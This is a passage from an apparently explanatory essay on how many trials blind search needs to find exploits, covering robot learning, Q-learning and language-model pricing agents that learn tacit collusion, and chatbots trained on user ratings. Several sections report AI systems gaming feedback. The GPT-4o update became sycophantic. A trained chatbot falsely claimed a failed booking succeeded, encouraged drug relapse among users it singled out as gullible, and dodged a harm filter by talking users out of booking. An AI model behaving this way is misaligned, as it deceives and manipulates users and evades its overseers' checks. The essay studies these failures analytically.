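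Similarly, an agent that only needs to become optimal on average over time is either destroyed or stops facing opportunities for destruction with any regular frequency. The theorems use the No Heaven assumption, but they hold without it for all the asymptotically optimal agents known when the paper appeared.

Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that an agent can get from any situation to any other. Cohen and colleagues argue that this assumption may have misled researchers about how to explore safely. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he couldn't find out without taking the risk.

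The theorem gives no timescale, and a searcher that wants one exploit can stop as soon as it finds it, so the search need not end in disaster. Whether success or disaster comes first depends on *p* and *h*. The theorem also applies beyond blind search, including to sophisticated agents that keep a probability for every possible model of the world and explore where they expect to learn most, so a world model doesn't protect an agent whose design forces it to test every possibility.

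An agent can avoid this outcome by giving up the guarantee. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its expected reward given its beliefs, may stop exploring once it judges that another experiment isn't worthwhile. In a simplified example, one action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown moment and 1 afterwards, but there is a 50 percent chance that this moment never comes. At the start, trying the uncertain action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If it tries the action at step 100 and again gets nothing, the probability that the moment never comes has risen to about 99 percent. Any further test would have an expected value of at most about 0.46, so the agent does better by continuing to take the certain ½.

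Cohen and his co-authors propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. It asks the mentor to act when it expects to learn a lot from watching, and otherwise takes the actions it expects to work best. They prove that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that it asks for help less and less often. Its safety depends on the mentor avoiding dangerous experiments, because the proof concerns rewards and doesn't rule out harm. Mentee can outperform its mentor by making better use of what it has seen, but it would struggle to discover an exploit that requires actions no sensible mentor would take.

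## What robot learning shows about the number of physical trials

Researchers who train robots by trial and error usually report how many attempts the robots made or how long they practised, so these calculations can be compared with measured figures. The figures have fallen sharply. In 2016, robot arms made more than 800,000 attempts to learn to pick up household objects. Some robots now learn a task in less than an hour, and several of their training methods use no world model.

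### Hundreds of thousands of grasps

*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment at Google in which between 6 and 14 robot arms reached into bins of household and office objects over two months. A neural network learned from these attempts to predict how likely the gripper was to pick something up, given a camera image and a proposed movement. To choose a movement, the controller generated 64 random candidates, kept the six with the best predictions, and generated new candidates near those.

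In a test on unfamiliar objects, the system succeeded on 80 percent of attempts, compared with 65 percent for a hand-designed system and 31 percent for random movements. In a harder test, the robot removed objects from a bin without putting them back. Its failure rate was 47.5 percent when the network had learned from roughly the first eighth of the training attempts, 25 percent with half of them, and 17.5 percent with all of them.

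Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, improved on this with seven arms and 580,000 attempts. The attempts took about 800 robot hours, or roughly five seconds each, about as long as a trial on Thompson's chip. This amounted to less than five days of continuous running per arm, spread over four months. The resulting policy succeeded on 87 percent of attempts with unfamiliar objects. The robots then made another 28,000 attempts using the latest policy as it continued to learn, which raised the success rate to 96 percent.

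The main reward was 1 if the gripper held an object above a certain height at the end of the attempt, and 0 otherwise. Although nobody rewarded any particular technique, the robots learned to separate blocks that lay close together and to knock over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to grasp. The 2016 system had also learned to pick up soft objects such as sponges by pushing one finger into the middle. These techniques are legitimate solutions rather than exploits, but they show that trial and error on physical objects can find methods the designers did not specify.

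In both projects, the robots' early attempts had a fair chance of success. Random movements in the 2016 experiment picked something up on 10 to 30 percent of attempts, so an arm's first success took about three to ten attempts on average. Kalashnikov and colleagues gave their robots more freedom of movement, which would have made random success very rare, so they started with a script that succeeded 15 to 30 percent of the time. They switched to the learned policy once its success rate reached 50 percent.

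### A hand trained in simulation

OpenAI trained neural networks to control a robot hand using only simulated practice. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), a network learned to turn a block from about 100 years of this practice, which OpenAI's computers ran in about 50 hours. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) used about 13,000 years. OpenAI varied the simulator's friction, object sizes and other properties so that the network could handle the real hand as one more variation. The real hand solved the cube from the hardest starting positions about 20 percent of the time. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, and the network learned only how to move the fingers.

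Training in simulation replaces physical trials with computing and engineering. Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025) note in *SLAC* that researchers may spend months tuning a simulator to match a real robot, often separately for each new task. They add that sponges, pouring water and pen marks remain very hard to simulate accurately.

### Learning more from each attempt

Much of the later fall in trial counts comes from using the same attempt many times. The robot's computer keeps a replay buffer, a store of past situations, actions and results, and trains on samples from it repeatedly. Q-learning, the method behind QT-Opt, is well suited to this. It estimates a value *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward the robot can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. In its basic form, each stored result moves this estimate towards

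*r* + γ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the situation that followed, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there. The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The formula uses what happened after the action, regardless of which policy chose it. Old attempts therefore remain useful after the policy changes, and they don't need the unstable weights that Yang describes for late results.

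Q-learning still counts as model-free. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (Anzalone, 2026) distinguishes a value function such as *Q* from a model of the environment. QT-Opt could estimate whether a grasp would work, but not where the object would land.

*NFQ2.0* (Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller, 2025) shows how far replay can reduce the number of attempts. Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller modernised a 20-year-old form of Q-learning and tested it on a cart that slides along a rail with a pole hanging from it. The program had to swing the pole up and balance it by moving the cart, without demonstrations or a model of the cart. The cart was a commercial product made from standard industrial parts, and commands took about a tenth of a second to have any effect.

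In five independent runs, the program found its best policy after an average of 93 attempts of up to 20 seconds each. The earlier version had needed an average of 392 shorter attempts in a similar task. The cart moved for about 40 minutes during the first 120 attempts. Lange and colleagues also ran a test after every training attempt, which roughly doubled the use of the cart.

The runs followed a similar course. At first the cart hit the ends of the rail. Within about 30 attempts it had usually begun to swing the pole higher, and within 40 the pole had gone over the top. Most runs then went through a "windmill" phase, in which the pole spun faster and faster, before the program learned to catch and balance it.

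Lange and colleagues also trained new networks on the recordings of 134 attempts from one run, without new exploration. These networks balanced the pole about as well as the policy from the original run. The recordings therefore contained enough information, and using it required only more computing. Each recalculation passes information about good results one step back along a recorded attempt, so the networks needed 64 to 80 recalculations to learn from successful swings of 45 to 70 steps. The researchers still had to test the policies on the real cart to decide when to stop training, because more training could make the policies worse.

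Heavy replay also works on a walking robot. In *A Walk in the Park* (2022), Laura Smith, Ilya Kostrikov and Sergey Levine used a model-free method to teach a four-legged robot to walk in about 20 minutes.

### Narrowing what a robot can try

A robot that controls every joint separately can make an enormous number of useless movements. Hu and colleagues reduced this number by first training a network to turn simple commands into sequences of movements. They did so in a rough simulator that took less than 20 minutes to build for each setting and contained neither the final task nor its reward. The training aimed to maximise

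Σᵢ [ *I*(*S*ᵢ; *Z*ᵢ) − λ *I*(*S*₋ᵢ; *Z*ᵢ) ].

Here *Z*ᵢ is one part of a command, *S*ᵢ is the feature of the scene it should control, such as the camera's direction, and *S*₋ᵢ is all the other features. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards commands that have a clear effect, and the second penalises side effects. The researchers recommend a small λ, such as 0.1, because some side effects are unavoidable. They also penalised collisions, strong forces and sudden movements.

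A two-armed robot on wheels learned by trial and error which commands to give. It practised for 50 minutes on each of four tasks, such as wiping a whiteboard or sweeping rubbish into a bag it was holding. In ten test attempts per task, it succeeded seven to nine times. Policies trained in simulation for each task and used unchanged on the robot succeeded zero to four times.

The narrower choice also made practice safer. Over the four tasks, the robot broke the safety limits 5 times during training, compared with 45 times for a method that learned from scratch with the full range of movements. A third method, which continued training a simulated policy on the real robot, broke them 130 times. If each violation had a one-in-ten chance of wrecking the robot, a training run with the average number of violations for its method would finish without a wreck about 88 percent of the time with the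 simple commands, 31 percent from scratch, and 3 percent with the third method.

The preparation took ten million simulated steps, compared with 30,000 real ones. At ten steps a second, that is about 12 days of simulated practice for 50 minutes of real practice.

### Demonstrations and corrections

People can also show a robot roughly what to do. *SERL* (2024), by Jianlan Luo and colleagues, combines a few demonstrations with model-free learning. Robot arms learned to insert parts into a circuit board, route a cable and move objects in 25 to 50 minutes per task, with near-perfect success. A follow-up, HIL-SERL, used 20 to 30 demonstrations and had a person take over briefly whenever the robot was going wrong. It reached similar success on harder tasks in about one to two and a half hours.

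Demonstrations let the robot skip the long initial period in which nothing works, and corrections keep later practice near useful situations. Hu and colleagues tested SERL on their two-armed robot without demonstrations or corrections, and it failed all 40 test attempts. Their tasks also differed, involving the robot's whole body, so the demonstrations may explain only part of the difference in results.

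### Practice in a learned model

The remaining way to save physical trials is to train in a learned model, as Dreamer 4 did for Minecraft. In *DayDreamer* (2022), Philipp Wu and colleagues applied an earlier Dreamer method to a four-legged robot. The robot collected experience while a network learned to predict the results of its actions, and the policy trained on those predictions. Starting on its back, the robot learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour.

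Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, trained a robot on recordings of a person operating a robot arm, without giving it the operator's commands or a reward. The robot had to infer a reward by comparing the recordings with its own behaviour. Before each action, it generated many possible plans, predicted their results with a learned model, and favoured those with the highest predicted reward.

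In under 40 minutes, the robot learned to pick up an object and place it elsewhere. Its success rate peaked at 82 percent and was 68 percent at the end of training. With the model but no planning, the best result was 16 percent, and with neither it was zero. A model-free method also scored zero after the same amount of practice, even though it received the operator's commands and a hand-designed reward.

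Xue, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WorldSample*, measured what a learned model added to HIL-SERL. Their program took a recorded movement of a robot arm, altered it slightly, generated a video of the probable result, and used a second network to judge whether the altered movement would have succeeded. Because such videos can be wrong, the program gave them less weight while the policy was uncertain. The weight was

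ρ = ρ_max / (1 + κ*H*ᵖ),

where *H* measures the randomness of the policy's choices, and κ and *p* control how fast the weight falls as *H* rises. If both are 1, the weight is half its maximum when *H* is 1 and a quarter when *H* is 3.

Across five tasks, the average success rate rose from 56 to 82 percent, while training steps fell from 56,000 to 23,000. Training time fell less, from 83 to 64 minutes. On the hardest task, an assembly, the robot still succeeded only 42 percent of the time after two hours.

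The video model had already learned from a large general collection of videos, but at first it predicted this robot's movements badly. Further training on human demonstrations alone helped only a little. Training on the robot's own attempts, including its failures, raised the score on a standard measure of image similarity from 0.334 to 0.906, where 1 is a perfect match. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes a similar limit for pretrained robot models that connect images and language to actions: a robot that recognises a new cup does not necessarily know how to grip it. Pretraining may reduce the number of physical trials, but in this experiment the robot's own attempts still supplied information that the general videos lacked.

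### Savings with and without a world model

The table gives the main results together. The success rates come from different tasks and tests, so they don't rank the methods.

| Work | Task | Physical practice | Success | Supplied beforehand | Learned world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | Grasp objects | Over 800,000 attempts, 6–14 arms | 80% | Success detector, sloped bins | No |
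| Kalashnikov and colleagues | Grasp objects | About 608,000 attempts, 7 arms | 96% | Success detector, starting script | No |
| OpenAI (2019) | Solve a Rubik's Cube | None in training, 1 hand | About 20% on the hardest positions | Simulator, solving program | No |
| *A Walk in the Park* | Walk | About 20 minutes, 1 robot | Learned to walk | Graded reward | No |
| Lange and colleagues | Balance a pole | 93 attempts on average, 1 cart | All 5 runs | Graded cost | No |
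| Hu and colleagues | Wipe and sweep | 50 minutes per task, 1 robot | 70–90% | Rough simulator, graded reward | No |
| *SERL* | Insert parts, route cable, move objects | 25–50 minutes per task, 1 arm | Near 100% | Demonstrations, success detector | No |
| HIL-SERL | Precise manipulation | About 1–2.5 hours per task, 1–2 arms | Near 100% | 20–30 demonstrations, corrections | No |
| *DayDreamer* | Stand up and walk | About 1 hour, 1 robot | Learned to walk | Graded reward | Yes |
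| Han and colleagues | Pick up and place | Under 40 minutes, 1 arm | 82% at best, 68% at the end | Recordings, resets | Yes |
| Xue and colleagues | Five tasks | 64 minutes on average, 1 arm | 82% on average | 20 demonstrations, corrections, video model | Yes |

The model-free results count against the strong claim that search without a world model always needs too many physical trials. The pole task is the clearest case because the program needed only about 100 attempts, without demonstrations, a simulator or a learned model. Model-free learning with demonstrations is weaker evidence because people had already shown the robot what a solution looked like.

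Learned models help, but how much is uncertain. Xue and colleagues' model cut the number of steps by a factor of about 2.4, far less than the exponential saving that Sun and colleagues prove is possible in constructed problems. In Han and colleagues' experiment, the robot succeeded with a model and failed completely without one. However, the inferred reward kept changing as the robot learned, which made the problem especially hard for several of the model-free versions.

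In both cases, the researchers who proposed a new method also ran the older methods they compared it with. HIL-SERL averaged 56 percent success in Xue and colleagues' tests, whereas its developers had reported near-perfect success on other tasks. Differences in tasks, tuning and human help may therefore matter as much as whether a method uses a world model.

### From known tasks to unknown exploits

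The number of trials used in robot training can overstate how many an exploit needs, because most of them go toward making a skill reliable. In the 2016 grasping experiment, robots moving at random first succeeded within about ten attempts on average. They made hundreds of thousands more so that grasping would work most of the time.

Measuring reliability also takes trials. Hu and colleagues' robot succeeded in seven of ten attempts at its hardest task, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. Measuring a rate near 50 percent to within 1.4 percentage points would take about 5,000 attempts. Lange and colleagues tested a policy from attempt 105 that looked fine in a single test but dropped the pole in several longer ones. An exploit, however, may achieve its purpose even if it works only once.

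But the low trial counts can be misleading, because the recent methods are efficient mainly at improving on partial success. Replay, for example, trains repeatedly on stored attempts. If every attempt so far has earned a reward of zero and all the estimates start at zero, the Q-learning formula gives 0 + γ × 0 for every stored action, so even a thousand rounds of training wouldn't indicate which action to try next. Lange and colleagues avoided this by giving positions near the centre of the rail a smaller penalty the closer the pole was to upright. They note that purely random movement would reach the balanced position very rarely, if ever.

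The number of attempts then matters as much as it does for any other blind search. If one attempt in a million works, and failures give no information, 800,000 attempts have about a 55 percent chance of finding the exploit. With 93 attempts, the chance is about 1 in 10,000. For 93 attempts to have an even chance, about one in 135 would have to work.

Other ways to reduce the number of trials depend on knowing what a solution looks like. Nobody can demonstrate an undiscovered exploit, and a person who corrects a robot will usually steer it back towards ordinary behaviour. Restricting the robot's movements can exclude the exploit altogether. The penalties that kept Hu and colleagues' robot from hitting things would also discourage any exploit that required hitting something.

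Published training times also leave out much of the preparation. Lange and colleagues chose several of their settings in preliminary simulations, and Kalashnikov and colleagues tested design choices in simulation before repeating the best ones with real-robot data. The sloped sides of the 2016 bins stopped objects from getting wedged in the corners, and staff replaced the objects from time to time. Researchers are also more likely to publish fast successes than failures. A searcher facing an unfamiliar target would have to choose settings and arrange resets without this preparation, and each mistake could use up real trials.

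This comparison assumes that the exploit is unrelated to the task the robot is learning. A flaw in the robot's own reward is different because the robot can search for it with the same resets, sensors and graded feedback that it uses to learn the intended behaviour. Levine and colleagues recognised that a robot that put objects back after each grasp could raise its score by repeatedly picking up the easy ones, so they added the test in which grasped objects were not put back.

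Lange and colleagues had to rule out a similar flaw. Hitting the end of the rail carried a penalty of 1 and ended the attempt, while each ordinary step carried a penalty of 0.01. With γ at 0.98, the total penalty for ordinary steps is at most 0.01 / (1 − 0.98) = 0.5, however long the attempt lasts, so staying on the rail always carried a smaller penalty than crashing. If they had set the crash penalty at 0.3, a program that had not yet learned to balance the pole would have done better by driving the cart into the end of the rail. The program could easily have found this exploit, since the cart hit the ends of the rail during its first few attempts.

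## Trial and error on people, markets and institutions

Customers, competitors and judges remember earlier attempts and change their behaviour, so trials on them cannot all start from the same conditions, as a robot arm's can. How quickly trials can be run also differs greatly between social targets. A large website can try a new message on a million visitors in a day, whereas a taxpayer usually files one return a year.

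### Sellers that learned to keep prices high

When two firms sell similar products, each can win customers by undercutting the other, which keeps prices low. Both would earn more if neither undercut the other. Competition law typically forbids firms to agree not to undercut each other, but it is much harder to apply to firms that keep prices high without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion. A pricing program that learned tacit collusion would have found an exploit, because competition law exists to prevent high prices.

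*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether blind search could find this exploit in a simulated market. In each period, two sellers each chose one of 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive level to just above the level a monopolist would choose. They used a simple form of Q-learning, the method that trained some of the grasping robots. Each seller had a table of 3,375 values to learn, one for each price it could choose after each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices. The sellers had no model of demand or of each other, and each updated only one value per period.

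The sellers explored by the ε-greedy method, choosing a random price with probability e⁻ᵝᵗ, where *t* is the number of periods so far and β determines how quickly the experimenting fades. The researchers measured the result by the profit gain,

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is a seller's average profit after learning, π_N is its profit under normal competition, and π_M is its profit if both sellers behave like a single monopolist. Over 10,000 combinations of settings, the average gain was between 70 and 90 percent.

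The sellers had learned to punish price cuts. If one lowered its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the old level. To check that this was not simply a failure to learn, Calvano and colleagues made the sellers care less about future profits, which weakened the threat of punishment. The gain fell from over 80 percent to 16 percent, and rounding to the available prices could account for up to 12 of those 16 points.

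With settings in the middle of the tested range, the sellers' strategies took an average of 850,000 periods to become stable. A seller cannot settle on a strategy while its rival is still behaving randomly, and at these settings the probability of a random price falls below 1 percent only after about 460,000 periods. If real firms changed their prices every hour, reaching stable strategies would take 97 years, and if they changed them daily, it would take more than 2,300 years. The sellers would also lose profit on badly chosen prices during much of that time.

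Calvano and colleagues acknowledge this problem but note that the sellers' profits began to rise long before learning was complete. Firms can also train their programs in simulation, where a session takes a few seconds of computing. To test how well such training transfers, the researchers paired trained sellers with new partners. The profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 percent, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. With more training, most of the gain returned in less than a tenth of the original training time. If each period lasts an hour, however, a tenth of the original 850,000 periods is still almost ten years. Financial markets are faster, and millions of interactions can take place there within days or even hours, but the simulated market does not represent how they work.

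A better algorithm also reduces the number of trials. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a more efficient model-free method in a similar simulated market, where the sellers saw only the market prices and their own profits. The sellers could reach high prices within 50,000 periods, or 5.7 years if prices change hourly. In 36 percent of the simulations, the sellers' punishments made undercutting for one period unprofitable. In the others, a seller could typically have gained only a few hundredths of a percent by undercutting.

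### Does a shortage of trials keep prices low?

Economists disagree about why Q-learning leads sellers to charge high prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, a 2025 review, cites work in which the effect disappeared when the sellers experimented enough. On this view, the sellers keep prices high because they have not learned that undercutting is profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that under certain conditions, Q-learning sellers that stop experimenting can lock in prices above the competitive level, and gives a minimum probability of this happening.

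If this explanation is right, expensive trials would not necessarily protect customers, because a firm that could afford only a few might keep a high price by mistake. Calvano and colleagues' results do not fit this explanation well. Their sellers' gains were generally largest when they experimented extensively, and at one setting with extensive experimentation, about half of the sessions ended with each seller responding optimally to the other. The 2025 review also finds little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices, so it may be that neither explanation applies to the software they use.

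Sellers built on language models need far fewer trials. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for both firms in a simulated market closely based on Calvano and colleagues'. In each period, the model received up to 100 periods of price and sales history and its own notes from the previous period, then wrote new notes and set a price. The researchers told it to maximise long-run profit but didn't mention collusion, and the two sellers could communicate only through their prices.

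The researchers did 21 runs of 300 periods with each of two sets of instructions and averaged the prices over the last 50 periods of each run. Both sets led to prices above the competitive level. Instructions that repeated the aim of long-run profit led to higher prices than instructions that mentioned the extra sales from undercutting, and the sellers' total profit came close to a monopolist's.

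The sellers' notes help explain this. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. When the researchers restarted the simulation with such a sentence in place of a seller's own plans, the seller set substantially higher prices. Fish and colleagues later found the same general result with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes another simulation, in which language-model firms with a memory divided markets among themselves without communicating.

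These language models began with extensive prior knowledge and could reason about their rivals, so none of them searched blindly. The table shows how much this matters for a firm that has to learn in a real market.

| Simulated sellers | Blind search? | Periods | One price a minute | One price an hour | One price a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Yes | 850,000 on average | 19 months | 97 years | 2,327 years |
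| Frick | Yes | Up to 50,000 | 5 weeks | 5.7 years | 137 years |
| Fish and colleagues | No | 300 | 5 hours | 12.5 days | 10 months |

### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence from a real market, German petrol stations. Pricing software became widely available in 2017, but no public record shows which stations adopted it, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of the changes occurred around the time the software became available.

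Stations that buy such software may differ from those that don't; for example, they might expect their profits to rise anyway. Assad and co-authors therefore estimated the effect of adoption using decisions by the brands' headquarters, which individual stations don't control. Their working paper reports that adoption raised a station's margin, the difference between its price and its costs, by 9 percent if it had competitors nearby. Stations without competitors saw no such increase. In markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software but rose by 28 percent if both did.

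One would expect this pattern if the programs had learned not to undercut each other. But the researchers could not see inside the software, so they could not tell whether it used trial and error at all. Blind search from scratch is unlikely, at least with hourly prices, because there was too little time. The years 2017 through 2020 contained about 35,000 hours, fewer than Frick's 50,000 periods and about 4 percent of the 850,000 in the first experiment. If the software did learn to keep prices high, it must have changed prices more often, trained elsewhere first, or used a more efficient method. It might instead have followed rules that its makers wrote. The study therefore shows that pricing software can harm real customers, but not that blind search was responsible.

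### Millions of trials on an online service

An online service can run trials on its users much faster. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search*, a 2026 paper, reports a four-day trial on the game platform Roblox. The trial tested a language model trained to expand users' searches into several related ones. A random 10 percent of traffic received results found with the model's help, while another 10 percent received the usual results. Users in the first group played 0.34 percent more games as a result of a search, counting only games played for more than a minimum time. If the model had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests.

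Few other social targets would allow such precise measurement. If the number of games per user has a standard deviation equal to its average, a test needs nearly two million users in each group to detect a difference of 0.34 percent at this level of significance. This test evaluated a finished model on real users and was not a blind search. A service that learned only from consecutive four-day tests could run about 91 a year. To run millions of trials, it has to count each user's response to each item or message as a trial.

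However, none of those trials can be rerun from the same starting state. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) points out that showing someone one item changes how they respond to the next, and proposes comparing items with a model that predicts how a user with a given history would respond.

Chatbot developers often combine live users with substitutes for them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for chatbots already in public use. The training started from real conversations, favouring those in which the chatbot's possible replies scored badly or varied a lot in quality. A reward model, a network trained to predict how good a reply is, scored the new replies. The developers then compared methods in tests on live users, and kept one training method because it led to more engagement. Users therefore saw only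 a small part of the search. The search was also guided rather than blind, because it began with a pretrained language model and used predictions of quality.

Such predictions match some kinds of real behaviour better than others. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a reward model predicted how likely users were to give a chatbot's reply a "Love" reaction. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the predicted scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real reactions. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.80 and 0.99. The developers also warn that long-term results, such as whether users keep coming back, are much harder to predict. A search that relies on these predictions will therefore tend to find ways of pleasing people quickly.

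Continuous learning from live users seems to be less common than the label "real-world" suggests. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that many papers with this label report only tests in simulators or on past data. Companies that use reinforcement learning in production usually confine it to one part of a larger system, train it on records of earlier decisions, and try each new version on a small share of users. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) used a fixed collection of real conversations to improve a language model. The researchers expect major gains from a model that keeps learning from its users after release, but left this for future work.

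### Chatbots rewarded for pleasing users

Optimising for users' approval has already caused a problem on a large service. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it pleased people at the expense of honest or helpful advice. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

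OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users sometimes give better ratings to replies that agree with them, so a model can improve its ratings without giving better answers, which is a form of specification gaming where people provide the score.

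The company's standard evaluations of the new version looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It completed the release on 25 April. The problem was clear by the 27th, and the next day the company began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

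In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Like the ratings, the test on live users measured whether people liked the replies, so it counted successful flattery as an improvement.

The users and their ratings were real, but the search was only partly blind because the model had already learned from pretraining how people flatter each other. The episode is also weaker evidence than an experiment, since several changes happened at once and OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment. It is therefore unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings alone.

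Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this process in isolation, with simulated users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developers had already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. In each round, the chatbot held many conversations, then learned from the ratings. It explored only through random variation in its replies.

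The chatbot learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one task, it had to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Simulated users gave bad ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another task, users described a desire to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again, and rewarded replies that supported it, so the chatbot learned to encourage them.

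Most real people would not reward such advice, so the researchers repeated the second task with a population in which only 2 percent of users did. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from details in their background, even when the background did not say they were gullible. It encouraged only them and gave the others appropriate advice.

The rarity of a weakness offers little protection when trials are plentiful. A service with a million rated conversations a day would have 20,000 of them with a group that makes up 2 percent of its users. A failed attempt would bring the chatbot nothing worse than a bad rating, and the service's operators might never notice anything unusual. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed little or no change in the trained chatbots.

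Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem by using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about its success but learned another exploit that the filter missed. It began to talk users out of booking, for instance by questioning whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

The search was blind in that it had no model of how a user would rate a reply, but it used a pretrained model that could already write persuasive and deceptive text. The researchers also chose the users' weaknesses themselves. They considered a similar experiment on real users too costly and ethically difficult, although they cite a study with human evaluators that found related effects in less dangerous situations. Training on conversations of up to ten steps became unstable and did not produce significantly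 more harm than training on one or two steps.

### Training a model to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, run between December 2024 and May 2025. Most participants discussed a political issue with a language model that tried to change their mind. Before and after the conversation, they rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing the final ratings with those of a control group.

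The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. In later conversations, a language model wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one predicted to change their opinion most. In a typical conversation of seven turns, the reward model therefore compared at least 84 replies, and the participant read seven of them.

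This raised the average effect of two open-source models by 2.3 percentage points. The smaller one, which can run on a laptop, improved from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Models that their developers had already trained extensively improved by only 0.6 points on average. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no significant effect.

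The 56,283 conversations averaged nine minutes each, or almost a year of continuous talking in total, but a recruitment website made it possible to run many at once. The trials involved real people and were fairly cheap, but the search was not blind, because it used pretrained models and a learned prediction of people's responses. In this it was much like the earlier experiment that trained a program on a network before the program steered real people's choices.

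Models were most persuasive when they gave people many factual claims, rather than through some hidden flaw in human psychology. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive, about as much as the reward model added for the open-source models. Adapting the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

However, training for persuasion also made the models less accurate. With the reward model, the open-source models made more claims, and the share of accurate ones fell by 2.2 points. For the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate an effect of 15.9 points, with almost 30 percent of the claims inaccurate. The false claims may not be why people were persuaded, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. But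 a search that measures only changes of opinion does not penalize false claims.

### Courts, legislatures and elections

These results are hard to apply to elections because the researchers surveyed participants' opinions and did not measure votes. Elections are also rare, and the secret ballot hides who changed their vote, so a campaign cannot match the result to individual conversations. Between elections, it can run thousands of cheap trials on opinions, but how well the survey results would carry over to votes is unknown. After a month, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that many people would hold long political discussions with a chatbot without being paid.

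Courts allow even fewer attempts. A lawsuit can take years, the other side has a strong incentive to expose a weak argument, and the decision is usually public. In many legal systems, a higher court's ruling also binds the lower courts, so one defeat can rule out the same argument for everyone. If one new argument in a thousand would succeed and each took a year to decide, a litigant who tried them one at a time would need a thousand years on average to win.

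Unlike most other targets, courts usually explain in writing why an argument failed, which can show the losing side what to change. Blind search would ignore the explanation and use only the result. A searcher that can read the judgment might learn more from one case than a blind searcher could from hundreds.

Trials in a legislature are also visible. A proposed amendment has a named sponsor, and opponents can read it before the vote. A loophole that gets through may still last for years, because closing it can require another law.

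Tests of automated search for legal loopholes have used simulations of the law. In *Detecting tax evasion* (2016), Erik Hemberg and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to search for sequences of transactions that reduced a simulated taxpayer's bill, while a second population of audit rules evolved to detect those sequences. The search was blind and met Schneier's conditions, since the researchers had coded the relevant tax rules and could score each scheme. But they demonstrated it on a known type of tax scheme, and no real tax authority or court judged the results.

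## How much prior knowledge reduces the trials AI agents need

The burglar at the six-digit keypad had only about a 0.01 percent chance of finding the code before an arrest when the red light came on after the sixth digit and each wrong code carried a 1 percent risk. If the burglar knows enough about the owner to narrow the million codes to 1,000, the chance rises to 10 percent, and with ten codes left it is about 96 percent. For *N* equally likely codes, none of them tried twice, and a risk *h* per wrong code, the chance is

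(1 − (1 − *h*)ᴺ) / (*N* × *h*).

The keypad and the risk are the same in all three cases. Only the burglar's prior knowledge differs.

Agents built on language models start with a lot of prior knowledge, so they may need far fewer trials than a blind searcher, as language-model sellers did in simulated markets.

### A hallucinated success in NetHack

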